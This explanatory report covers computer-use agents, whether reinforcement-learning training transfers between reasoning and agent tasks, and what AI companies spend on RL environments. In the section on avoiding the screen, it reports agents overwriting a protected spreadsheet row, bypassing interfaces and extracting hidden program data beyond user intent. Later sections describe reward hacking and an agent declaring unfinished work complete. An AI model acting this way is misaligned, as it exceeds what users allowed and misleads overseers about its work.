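Anthropic released computer use with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, before it had a reasoning model. In *Developing a computer use model* (2024), the company wrote that it had trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and was surprised by how quickly the skill generalized. It also wrote that training the model to count pixels accurately was critical, because mouse commands depend on it. So the model needed special training to measure the screen but little practice with individual programs. That is roughly what the transfer view would predict, although Claude still completed only 22% of the tasks it was tested on.

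OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent followed in January 2025. Steel describes it as combining GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning, so its score, like o3's, reflects two kinds of improvement.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that OpenAI later bought hundreds of copied websites, at about $20,000 each, to train and develop its ChatGPT Agent. They also report that computer use had been a high priority for Anthropic for some time. Neither company would have had much reason to go further if training on a calculator and a text editor had been enough for reliable work.

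Some models reason well but operate screens badly, which is the clearest sign that reasoning alone is not enough. Wizwand lists OSWorld-Verified scores of 8.6% for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting and 20.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. GUI-OWL-1.5-8B, a small model built for screen work, scored 52.3%. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI launched with a built-in ability to control a computer through screenshots, scored 75%. General reasoning did not improve nearly as much between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

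The 8.6% probably understates what GPT-5.2 could do. The software company UiPath had already reached 53.6% with the older GPT-5 in a scaffold made for screens. A model that can't click accurately fails nearly every task, however good its decisions are, and a suitable scaffold can make up for much of that weakness. But this also means that a large part of the score depends on something other than reasoning.

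OSAgent, from the startup TheAGI Company, shows that direct practice can produce a high score on OSWorld. The company trained a general reasoning model with reinforcement learning on OSWorld's virtual machines and in its own browser environments. It reported a score of 76% in October 2025, ten points above the score Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 a month later. Some of that lead may come from practising on the same machines as the test.

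Having a model reason more has had a smaller and less consistent effect. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got further through the workflows with maximum thinking than with medium, raising its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5%. But it didn't finish more of them. Its strict score went from 9.3% to 8.3%, a difference of about one task.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. Its ScreenSpot-Pro score rose by 16 points, while its general score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was almost the same as Sol's, at 61.2 against 60.9. But Astra also gained 15 points in mathematics, on FrontierMath Tier 4, so the improvement wasn't limited to screen skills. OpenAI attributes the model to advances in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

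Some newer computer-use training seems to focus less on clicking and more on judgment. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes turning workflows from Ironclad, a maker of contract software, into training tasks. OpenAI wants models to learn a business's rules, carry out long workflows and verify that the result meets the original request. A model could use all these abilities without a screen, so some of the money spent on computer-use training may now go towards general skill at long tasks.

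### The same question as text and as a web page

Amazon's *Portable Reasoning* comes closer to isolating the effect of using a screen. It presented questions from academic tests, such as the grade-school problems in GSM8K, in two ways. In one, the model received the question as text and wrote an answer. In the other, it had to read the same question on a web page, click on a box and type the answer there.

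Accuracy dropped sharply on the web page, even though the problems were no harder. The model often described the input box and said it would type an answer, but skipped the working it would have written in a text reply. This suggests a third kind of failure, besides trouble locating things on the screen and poor decisions, in which a model has the reasoning ability but doesn't use it while operating a screen.

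Amazon then trained the model by reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems inside the web page, rewarding it only when it submitted a correct answer. The gap between the two versions became much smaller. The model also improved on the web-page version of questions about history, law and medicine, which were not part of this training, so it had evidently learned something about using the web page that was not specific to mathematics.

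The post gives no figures for any of this, and Amazon does not describe a comparison model that had the same amount of mathematics training in plain text. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the extra mathematics practice. Amazon also suggests that fine-tuning models to be efficient agents can suppress their reasoning by encouraging short, procedural replies. If that happened here, the training restored reasoning that earlier fine-tuning had suppressed, and a model without that suppression might have needed less training.

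### How far behind was computer use?

METR's 2025 post *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software, mathematics and science questions. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, with the estimate varying between passages of the post. At 50 times shorter, a 100-minute software horizon corresponds to two minutes of computer use. The computer-use horizon was doubling about as fast as the others but was about two years behind.

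The ratio rests on weak data. METR had two computer-use benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, and only OSWorld required the models to read images. For OSWorld, METR had only the models' overall scores, not their results on individual tasks, so it could not measure how quickly success fell as tasks got longer and assumed the same slope as in its software tests. It estimated human times from the lengths of demonstrations, adjusted for the 72% human success rate, and took agents' scores from a public leaderboard that mixed different scaffolds.

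METR offered inaccurate clicking as one explanation for models' poor results on OSWorld, because the OSWorld paper had traced 75% of the failures in its examples to it. But METR noted that inaccurate clicking might not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models received the structure of each web page as text. So even in early 2025, difficulty locating things in an image was probably not the only reason models did poorly.

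The longer tasks in OSWorld 2.0 allow a rough update. If every task took the median of 96 minutes, METR's formula with its usual slope (β = 0.86 in natural logarithms) gives this horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, whose strict score was 18.2%:

h = 96 × exp( ln(0.182/0.818) / 0.86 ) ≈ 17 minutes

Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had a software horizon of about 12 hours, around 40 times as long. Given the confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate, the ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to more than 200. So the gap may not have closed since 2025, even though scores on the original OSWorld had more than doubled.

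But a gap of that size no longer measures skill with a screen, because passing all 27 checkpoints is demanding in any medium and most of the failures XLANG Lab describes have nothing to do with clicking. The formula also fits the results poorly. A 17-minute horizon implies a success rate of at least 30% on tasks under 45 minutes, but the best models completed only 20% to 24% of them. XLANG Lab concluded that time-horizon trends from software transfer only partially to computer use.

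### Can agents avoid the screen?

An agent can often do the work without using the screen. It can edit a spreadsheet by running a short script, or get data from a web service through its programming interface, a set of commands that one program uses to control another. Agents already use these methods a lot. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between those methods and the screen. Some scaffolds encourage agents to combine the two. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, lets an agent both click and drag in a virtual machine and run commands there.

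Avoiding the screen let GPT-5.5 use far fewer tokens, but may also have led it to finish fewer tasks. It reached almost the same partial score as Opus 4.7 with about a quarter of the output tokens, but completed 13% of the tasks, compared with 18% for Opus. On a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus kept the spreadsheet intact but overlooked one of the approvals. The two models differ in other ways, and XLANG Lab analysed only one run of each, so their use of the screen may not explain the difference in completion rates.

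In *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), Steelman Labs argues that this avoidance is a weakness because agents use enormous amounts of computing power to avoid clicking, and their workarounds don't generalize to real visual interfaces. The company is promoting a different approach, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Workarounds can also go beyond what the user intended. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs and extracted hidden information from the programs in about 14%.

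Some software has no programming interface, and connecting an agent to software that has one takes work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI designed GPT-6 Astra to navigate programs as a person does, so that developers would not have to build a connection to each one. Website owners can still refuse agents that can operate a screen. Kourabi and Patel describe Amazon doing so with ChatGPT Agent.

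It is uncertain how much work depends on operating a screen. According to XLANG Lab, graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which draws its tasks from many professions. Programming agents need graphical software even less, and some have worked for days without it. An agent can therefore be highly autonomous without being able to click accurately, but it would be unable to do jobs that require software with only a graphical interface.

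## Does training in one carry over to the other?

Researchers can learn more about where an ability came from by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another than by comparing finished models. They have done this in several experiments, many with small models, and the results vary with the direction of transfer and the training method.

### Learning from a group of attempts

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, or a close relative. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and gives each one a credit, which is its reward minus the group's average:

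Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)

Here G is the number of attempts, Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i and Aᵢ is its credit. Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if its credit is positive and less likely if its credit is negative, with a stronger effect for larger credits. DeepSeek (2025) gives this version in its report on DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model that can reason at length while using tools. Some versions also divide the credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

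Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the billing repair, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. If two attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives each success a credit of 0.75 and each failure a credit of −0.25.

| Attempts that pass | Group average | Credit for a pass | Credit for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
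| 0 of 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

When every attempt fails, each has exactly the average reward, so its credit is zero. The model learns nothing from the task, even if one attempt came close. Tasks the model rarely solves are nearly as useless. If it succeeds 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain a success.

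Developers can remove tasks that a model never solves, or give partial credit on them. DeepSeek discarded the synthetic agent tasks that its model failed to solve in 100 attempts. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gave a model partial credit for each requirement it met in a set of office tasks. This raised the share of tasks that produced any reward from 16.8% to 82.7%.

Reinforcement learning therefore mainly strengthens behavior that the model already shows occasionally. A better reasoner should reach a correct result by chance on more agent tasks, which would give the training more successes to reinforce. Better reasoning could thus reduce the amount of agent training needed without replacing it.

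### Why long tasks are harder to train on

GRPO with a single reward at the end doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because every step of an attempt gets the same credit. Adding a small reward for each useful step may not fix this. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) gives an example in which the penalty for a failed attempt outweighs the small rewards for looking things up, so training discourages lookups that the agent needs.

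Training on tasks with several steps can also collapse. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on three simple games and a simulated online shop, with at most five turns per attempt. The game models had only 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the shop model had 3 billion. In a gambling game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the models improved and then got much worse. Their replies had become repetitive, which Wang and colleagues call the "Echo Trap".

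This is a particular problem for a method that learns from differences between attempts, because similar attempts earn similar rewards and leave little credit to assign. In one run on a third game, about crossing a frozen lake, the spread of rewards fell sharply at training step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. That run used PPO, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each step separately. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied results prevented the collapse.

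The models' written reasoning also shrank during training, from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps of Sokoban. A model trained without written reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles, almost the same as the 21.5% for a model trained with it. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the outcome often fails to distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. Longer tasks might have made reasoning more useful, and larger models can train stably for longer. DeepSeek trained V3.2 for thousands of steps on a mixture of reasoning, agent and other tasks.

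Agent training is also slow because each update needs complete attempts. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (Mehta et al., 2026) reports that a successful attempt at one of Surge's office tasks takes 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls and 80,000 to 100,000 tokens. Eight successful attempts at one task would take at least 640,000 tokens.

Even a very light environment adds a lot of training time. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a simple search tool. Reinforcement learning on 200 questions took about 55 hours on one graphics processor, while training the model to reproduce worked examples (imitation) took 12 minutes on the same questions.

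### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on mathematics alone. One copy learned by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers. Another learned by imitating correct solutions from a larger model, including its long chains of thought. These are some of the scores:

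| Test | What it measures | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | Contest programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench | Questions about planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

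Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved science and programming without harming the ability to follow instructions. Imitation raised the mathematics score almost as much but damaged other abilities. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference when they compared more than 20 published reasoning models. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and word choice less than imitation did. Poor transfer after imitation may therefore reflect damage from imitation as well as the limits of reasoning.

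Huan and colleagues classify the planning result as "agent planning", but ACPBench consists only of questions about plans, and the model never has to carry one out. The gain is also suspiciously large, since both methods raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score by more than 50 points. That model had no training as an assistant, so much of the gain may have come from learning to answer questions in the expected form. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning carries over to other questions, but it doesn't test whether reasoning carries over to acting.

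DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant of DeepSeek-V3.2, could have been used to test whether training in reasoning carries over to agent tasks. In its final reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used only reasoning data and relaxed the penalty for long answers. Speciale scored 99.2% on a February 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 92.5% for the standard V3.2, and reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek tested the standard model on software repair, web search and tool use but reported no agent scores for Speciale, so it is unclear whether the extra reasoning made it a better agent, a worse one or neither. The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 on METR's tasks, which showed a small difference, remains the closer test, though R1 had little practice with tools.

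The standard V3.2 offers some indirect evidence, because it can act with its thinking on or off. Thinking raised its score on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified by only one point, from 72.1% to 73.1%, but added 7 to 12 points on three tests of using unfamiliar tools, MCP-Universe, MCP-Mark and Tool-Decathlon. DeepSeek had trained the model on more than 24,000 software tasks, but not with the environments or tools in its tool-use benchmarks. Reasoning may therefore help an agent most where it has had the least practice, but the pattern isn't consistent. Thinking added only three points on the customer-service test τ²-bench, which was also new to the model, but nine on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

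### From one kind of agent task to another

DeepSeek also tested how far agent training carries over. It used an AI agent to build 1,827 artificial environments, each with its own tools and tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, with a budget for meals and attractions that depends on the hotel's price. The model has to use the tools to look up hotels and prices, and a program checks the finished plan.

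These tasks were difficult even for good agents. On a sample of 50, the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp succeeded on the first attempt 12% of the time, and GPT-5 with thinking did so 62% of the time.

DeepSeek then took a version of V3.2 that had not yet had reinforcement learning and trained it only on these synthetic tasks, with long thinking switched off. Its scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe. This training included neither long reasoning nor the benchmarks, so the gains must have come from something more general in the agent tasks.

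For comparison, DeepSeek tested V3.2-Exp, whose agent training covered only search and code. It did no better on the three benchmarks than the version with no reinforcement learning, so practice at some kinds of agent work was not enough to improve others. Its reinforcement learning also included reasoning tasks, which didn't make up for the missing practice either. But V3.2-Exp was trained separately, so the amount and mixture of its training may also have differed in ways that affected the result.

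Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found transfer between less similar subjects in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a 122-billion-parameter model, on 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research and office services. None was a software-engineering task, but the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of work in code repositories, rose by 5.8 points.

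Ritchie and colleagues compared the model's work before and after training. After training, it read about as much material but repeated itself less, wrote shorter changes to the code, and was nearly twice as likely to run a formal test. In one task Surge AI describes, the model had to move some functions to a new place in a program. Before training, it checked that the new functions existed and declared the work complete, although other parts of the program still called the old ones. After training, it searched for those calls and corrected them. The model probably knew enough programming to do this all along, so the improvement looks more like thoroughness than knowledge.

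Surge has a commercial interest in this conclusion. All four authors work there, and Surge AI's *New Frontier data and RL environments, off the shelf* advertises the kind of product that the experiment makes look valuable. Ritchie and colleagues call the link between long tasks and better programming a hypothesis. Training another copy of the model on self-contained questions for the same amount of time would help test it.

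The office tasks may also have overlapped with programming. Mehta and colleagues, who use the same 363 tasks, list terminal and Bash work among the categories. Programming agents constantly use Bash, a command language, so some of the gain could come from practice with a shared tool.

Daniel Vaughan (2026), in an account of Mehta and colleagues' experiment, reports that Surge trained the model by imitation before using reinforcement learning. After both stages, its success rate had risen by 17.3 points on office tasks held back from training, 9.6 on the tool-use benchmark Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-bench and 3.5 on BFCL-V4, a test of tool calling. The gain was largest on the held-back tasks, as we would expect if only part of the improvement carries over. However, there were only 40 of those tasks.

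Within programming, the gains can be larger. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks written by experts. The training improved Kimi K2.7 Code, a model already built for programming, by 4.7 to 20 points on six outside benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks came out after the researchers had collected the training data, so their tasks are less likely to have leaked into it. The 20-point gain came from a test of building software over several hours, where the model completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. The model had not trained with the scaffold it used on that test.

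The study attributes the improvement to a better way of finishing work, since the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. Ritchie and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about office tasks. Both conclusions fit the idea that agents can learn general habits, such as checking results, from particular kinds of work.

Training on one kind of task doesn't always improve performance on another. Training on search and code tasks did not improve V3.2-Exp's general tool use, whereas training on Surge's office tasks seems to have improved programming. The variety of tasks may be one reason, since Surge's covered 27 categories and DeepSeek's synthetic tasks came from more than 1,800 environments. That would fit Amodei's expectation that reinforcement learning will generalize better as the range of tasks widens, but neither company varied the range while keeping the amount of training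 fixed.

### From household tasks to mathematics and science

In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agent data can improve reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B on data from ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household jobs such as cleaning a spoon and putting it on a table. For each step of an expert agent's successful run, they paired the expert's action with one Qwen3-8B had proposed. The model saw both in random order, reasoned about them and received a reward for choosing the expert's.

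The model trained on these choices improved slightly on tests of mathematics and science, neither of which was in the training:

| Training on household tasks | MATH-500 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 51.5% |
| Imitating the expert | 87.0% | 44.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 87.1% | 52.4% |
| Choosing between actions | 87.7% | 53.4% |

The gain in mathematics is about four questions out of 500. The gain in science, 1.9 points, is about as large as the standard deviation of the untrained model's score across three runs, so it could easily be noise. The clearest effect is the drop of almost seven points in science after imitation training. The demonstrations contained little extended reasoning, and copying them seems to have made the model worse at it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the household tasks then returned the imitation-trained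 model's science score to about its original level.

The training with pairs of actions is also an odd example of agent training. The model only answers questions about which action is better, so the training is closer to reasoning training on an agent's problems. It improved the model's acting much more than its mathematics. Without practising any complete task, the model improved from 50% to 62% on familiar household jobs and from 39% to 59% on jobs in unfamiliar settings. Imitating the expert raised the figure for familiar jobs to 86%, and reinforcement learning on whole tasks then raised it to 94%. Practice at judging actions can therefore carry over to performing them, at least within the same game, but practice at performing them helped much more.

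### From searching to new problems

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Earlier research on mathematics by Yue and colleagues suggested the second, because a model without this training caught up with the trained one when given enough attempts. Zhai and colleagues asked whether the same is true of tool use.

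Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to T rounds of interaction with a tool. They estimate it from n attempts, of which c succeed:

PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen attempts all fail. For example, if 2 of 64 attempts succeed, the measure is 3% for one attempt, 24% for eight and 100% for all 64. Researchers can learn whether a model can ever solve a problem by giving it more attempts, and whether it needs the tool to do so by giving it more rounds.

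Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 questions, one by GRPO and the other by imitation. Half were comparison questions, which need two independent searches, and half were bridge questions, which need a second search that depends on the first. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find the director's name. They then tested each copy on 100 new questions of each type and on 100 mathematics problems without a tool. Each copy had 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching.

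| Test | Measure | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge questions | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | 77 | 73 | 81 |
| Bridge questions | Success on a single attempt | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |
| Comparison questions | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Comparison questions | Success on a single attempt | 18.6% | 39.8% | 27.8% |
| Mathematics | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | 84 | 89 | 84 |
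| Mathematics | Success on a single attempt | 42.5% | 42.7% | 43.3% |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent could do on bridge questions. The trained copy solved five questions that the untrained copy never solved, and failed on one that the untrained copy solved. On those five, the untrained copy usually found the right first document but did not use it to form the right second search. This suggests that training improved how the agent used information more than how it searched, and that using information well depends as much on reasoning as on acting.

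But a net change of four questions is weak evidence. If training had only changed at random which hard questions the model solved, each of the six changes would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. A question can also look unsolvable by bad luck. If a model has a one-in-64 chance of solving it on each attempt, it will fail all 64 attempts more than a third of the time.

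Other scores in the experiment varied just as much. The copy trained by imitation solved five more mathematics problems than the untrained one, although its training contained no mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 78 bridge questions at step 850, one more than the untrained copy, and 81 at step 1,000. Zhai and colleagues trained only one copy by each method, so another run might have ended anywhere in that range.

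The comparison between the two trained copies is stronger. The copy trained by reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the copy trained by imitation did not, and missed one that the imitation copy solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The imitation copy also tried far fewer approaches, averaging 15 different search sequences per question compared with 46. But these results cover only two particular copies, and the imitation copy did better on single attempts at comparison questions.

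Single attempts may matter more for autonomy, because a person who delegates a task usually wants it to succeed the first time. Reinforcement learning made the model slightly less reliable on bridge questions when it had only one attempt. In mathematics, the trained copy solved three problems that the untrained copy had missed and missed three that it had solved, so practicing search on 200 questions left its mathematics score unchanged.

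### Transfer in each direction

This table groups the results by what researchers trained the model on and what they then tested. Small models here have up to 14 billion parameters.

| Practice | Test | Source | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Science and contest programming | Huan and colleagues | Small (14 billion) | +15 and +11 points |
| Reasoning only | Agent tasks | DeepSeek, Speciale | Large | Not reported |
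| Choosing between household actions | Acting in the same game | Liu, Liu and colleagues | Small (8 billion) | +12 points on familiar jobs |
| Synthetic tool tasks | Other tool use | DeepSeek | Large | Substantial gains on three tests |
| Search and code tasks | Other tool use | DeepSeek | Large | No gain |
| Office tasks | Software engineering | Ritchie and colleagues | Large (122 billion) | +5.8 points |
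| Coding tasks | Other coding tasks | *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* | Large | +4.7 to +20 points |
| Choosing between household actions | Mathematics and science | Liu, Liu and colleagues | Small (8 billion) | +0.8 and +1.9 points |
| Search questions | New two-step search questions | Zhai and colleagues | Small (7 billion) | +4 solvable questions out of 100 |
| Search questions | Mathematics | Zhai and colleagues | Small (7 billion) | No net change |
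| Sokoban | Length of reasoning in the game | Wang and colleagues | Small (0.5 billion) | 71% shorter |

The evidence that agent training does little for mathematics and science all comes from small models, while the evidence for transfer between agent tasks comes from large ones. Reinforcement learning depends on what a model can already do occasionally, and a large model can do more, so results from small models may understate how much agent training helps reasoning. The small models were also trained on narrow sets of household tasks and search questions, which are unlikely to teach a model of any size much mathematics.

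None of these experiments trained a large model only to reason and then tested it as an agent against an otherwise identical copy. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because transfer from reasoning to agency is the direction that matters most to the transfer view. Running Speciale and the standard V3.2 on the same agent benchmarks would come close to such a test.

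## What do AI companies pay for when they train agents?

By late 2026, AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on RL environments, although their models already reasoned very well. This looks like evidence that autonomy needs its own training. The companies can privately train a large model only to reason and then test it as an agent, an experiment nobody has published, and their purchases may reflect the results. But they could have other reasons to buy the environments.

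### Who builds environments, and what is in them

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who worked at environment startups, large AI companies and newer labs. Startups that make only environments compete with older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which can staff a big project quickly. AI companies also build environments themselves, to avoid paying a supplier's margin and to keep their training priorities secret. Software firms probably help when they partner with AI companies, as Shopify and Stripe have with OpenAI.

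Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 startups in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Anthropic was often a startup's first customer and worked with more than a dozen of them, possibly to push prices down. OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall. Google has less need to buy copies of office software because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail.

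An agent working in a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service, might have to find the five-year growth rates of several companies. The grader would compare the agent's figures with the correct ones. One copied program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one task.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one would discard a task once the success rate reached about 70%. The interviewees' main concern was reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might find the fix in a later version of the same repository. Suppliers revise a grader many times to close such loopholes, and customers are partly paying for this work.

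Mathematics and code came first because programs can check the answers. By the time of the interviews, one person thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking, while code remained a major source of demand and office work was growing quickly. Customers also wanted longer tasks that use several programs. The Information described AI companies teaching models to use Salesforce's customer records, Zendesk's support software and Cerner's health records.

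One supplier, OOAK, also moved from mathematics to office work. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, reports that its founder, Pierre-Louis Vouteau, approached OpenAI around the start of 2024 about building an AI tutor, but OpenAI bought the mathematics problems instead. OOAK now licenses emails, chats and project files from about 70 organizations and turns them into training environments. Its software replaces each person's name with the same substitute throughout, so a decision can still be traced from an email to a project ticket. Some records also show the outcome of the work, such as whether ordered goods reached the warehouse.

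### Prices

These are the prices that Barber and Denain collected. The website figure comes from Kourabi and Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis.

| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copied website | About $20,000 |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

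Two founders said a customer pays four or five times as much for exclusive use of an environment. A high price doesn't guarantee a good environment, and one researcher complained of buggy copies of websites that were useless for training. But a good one can be reused. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI pays for a copy of a website once and trains later models on it too, and it also feeds records of earlier attempts back into training.

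### How much have companies spent?

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. A few months later, *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), by the venture capital firm Wing VC, gave a much lower figure. Wing VC thought Anthropic was the largest buyer of coding and computer-use environments, but estimated that it spent only tens of millions of dollars a year. The firm expected that spending to grow three to five times into 2026. If Anthropic had been spending $50 million, it would then spend $150 million to $250 million, and if it had been spending $90 million, it would spend at most $450 million.

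Wing VC later invested in Bespoke Labs, which sells environments. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists Wing VC among the backers, along with insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A firm looking for such investments has more reason to exaggerate the market than to understate it, so its low estimate deserves some weight. The two figures may also cover different things, since Wing VC's excludes office work that involves neither code nor a screen.

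Sellers' revenues are a better guide to what companies spent in 2026 than budgets from the year before. OOAK told Shao in December that it was earning more than $100 million a year. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that Halluminate, which has nine employees and builds environments for financial work, had passed the middle of the eight-figure range in revenue, or roughly $50 million. Halluminate's customers included four of the five leading American developers of closed models. The Information reports that another startup, Fleet, increased its revenue from $1 million to more than $60 million within about a year.

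Together these three firms were earning more than $200 million a year, although the figures come from different months. Each company estimated its annual revenue by scaling up a shorter period. OOAK used two months and Fleet one quarter, so a single large contract could change the estimate a lot. The total market must be larger, since it includes dozens of other sellers and the environments that AI companies build for themselves. Anthropic could have spent $1 billion in this market, but we can't tell from the sellers' revenues whether it did.

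Broader figures for training data don't separate out spending on environments. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion, but Surge also supplies human experts and other data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data firms.

### Environments compared with computing power

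Barber and Denain compare Anthropic's reported $1 billion with a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. The $1 billion is about 5% of that projection, but it is a possible budget, and OpenAI is a larger company than Anthropic.

OpenAI's own figures give a higher share. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the company planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030. The $19 billion projection for research computing was roughly double the 2025 figure, so experts and environments would have cost about a tenth as much as research computing that year. The share for environments alone would be smaller. More recently, The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, put OpenAI's expected spending on model training in 2026 at $30 billion, three times the previous year's.

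The figure available for Anthropic is its computing commitments, which Mowshowitz (2026) puts at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. A billion dollars is about an eighth of 1% of that, but the commitments cover far more than research. They presumably run for years and include the computing power for serving customers.

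All these ratios understate what agent training costs, because a company that buys a task must also pay to train on it. Mechanize, a startup that sells environments, estimated this cost in August 2025. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, forecast that within about a year a typical attempt at a task would take 500,000 tokens. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, which was what customers paid to use the Grok 4 model. A model would make 64 attempts at the task in each training run, and the company would use the task in five runs:

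500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 × 5 = $2,400 per task

For 10,000 tasks, the costs would be as follows:

| Cost | Per task | 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Buying, at the low price | $200 | $2 million |
| Buying, at the high price | $2,000 | $20 million |
| Computing power, at Mechanize's forecast | $2,400 | $24 million |

Computing power would therefore cost more than the tasks, even at the high price. But the $2,400 forecast depends heavily on its assumptions. Attempts in August 2025 averaged about 100,000 tokens, which would reduce it to $480 per task. Successful attempts at Surge's office tasks in 2026 used no more tokens than that. Erdil and colleagues took their 64 attempts per task from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's report on that model describes groups of 16, which would cut the forecast to $600. The prices customers pay also include the seller's profit, so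 a company with spare chips would pay less to train its own model.

Erdil and colleagues used the estimate to argue that companies should buy better tasks. Spending $2,400 to train on a $100 task makes little sense if a flaw in the task wastes most of the computing power. They predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. The prices Barber and Denain heard some months later were mostly lower. Mechanize would benefit if its customers believed the argument for better tasks.

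### What does the spending imply?

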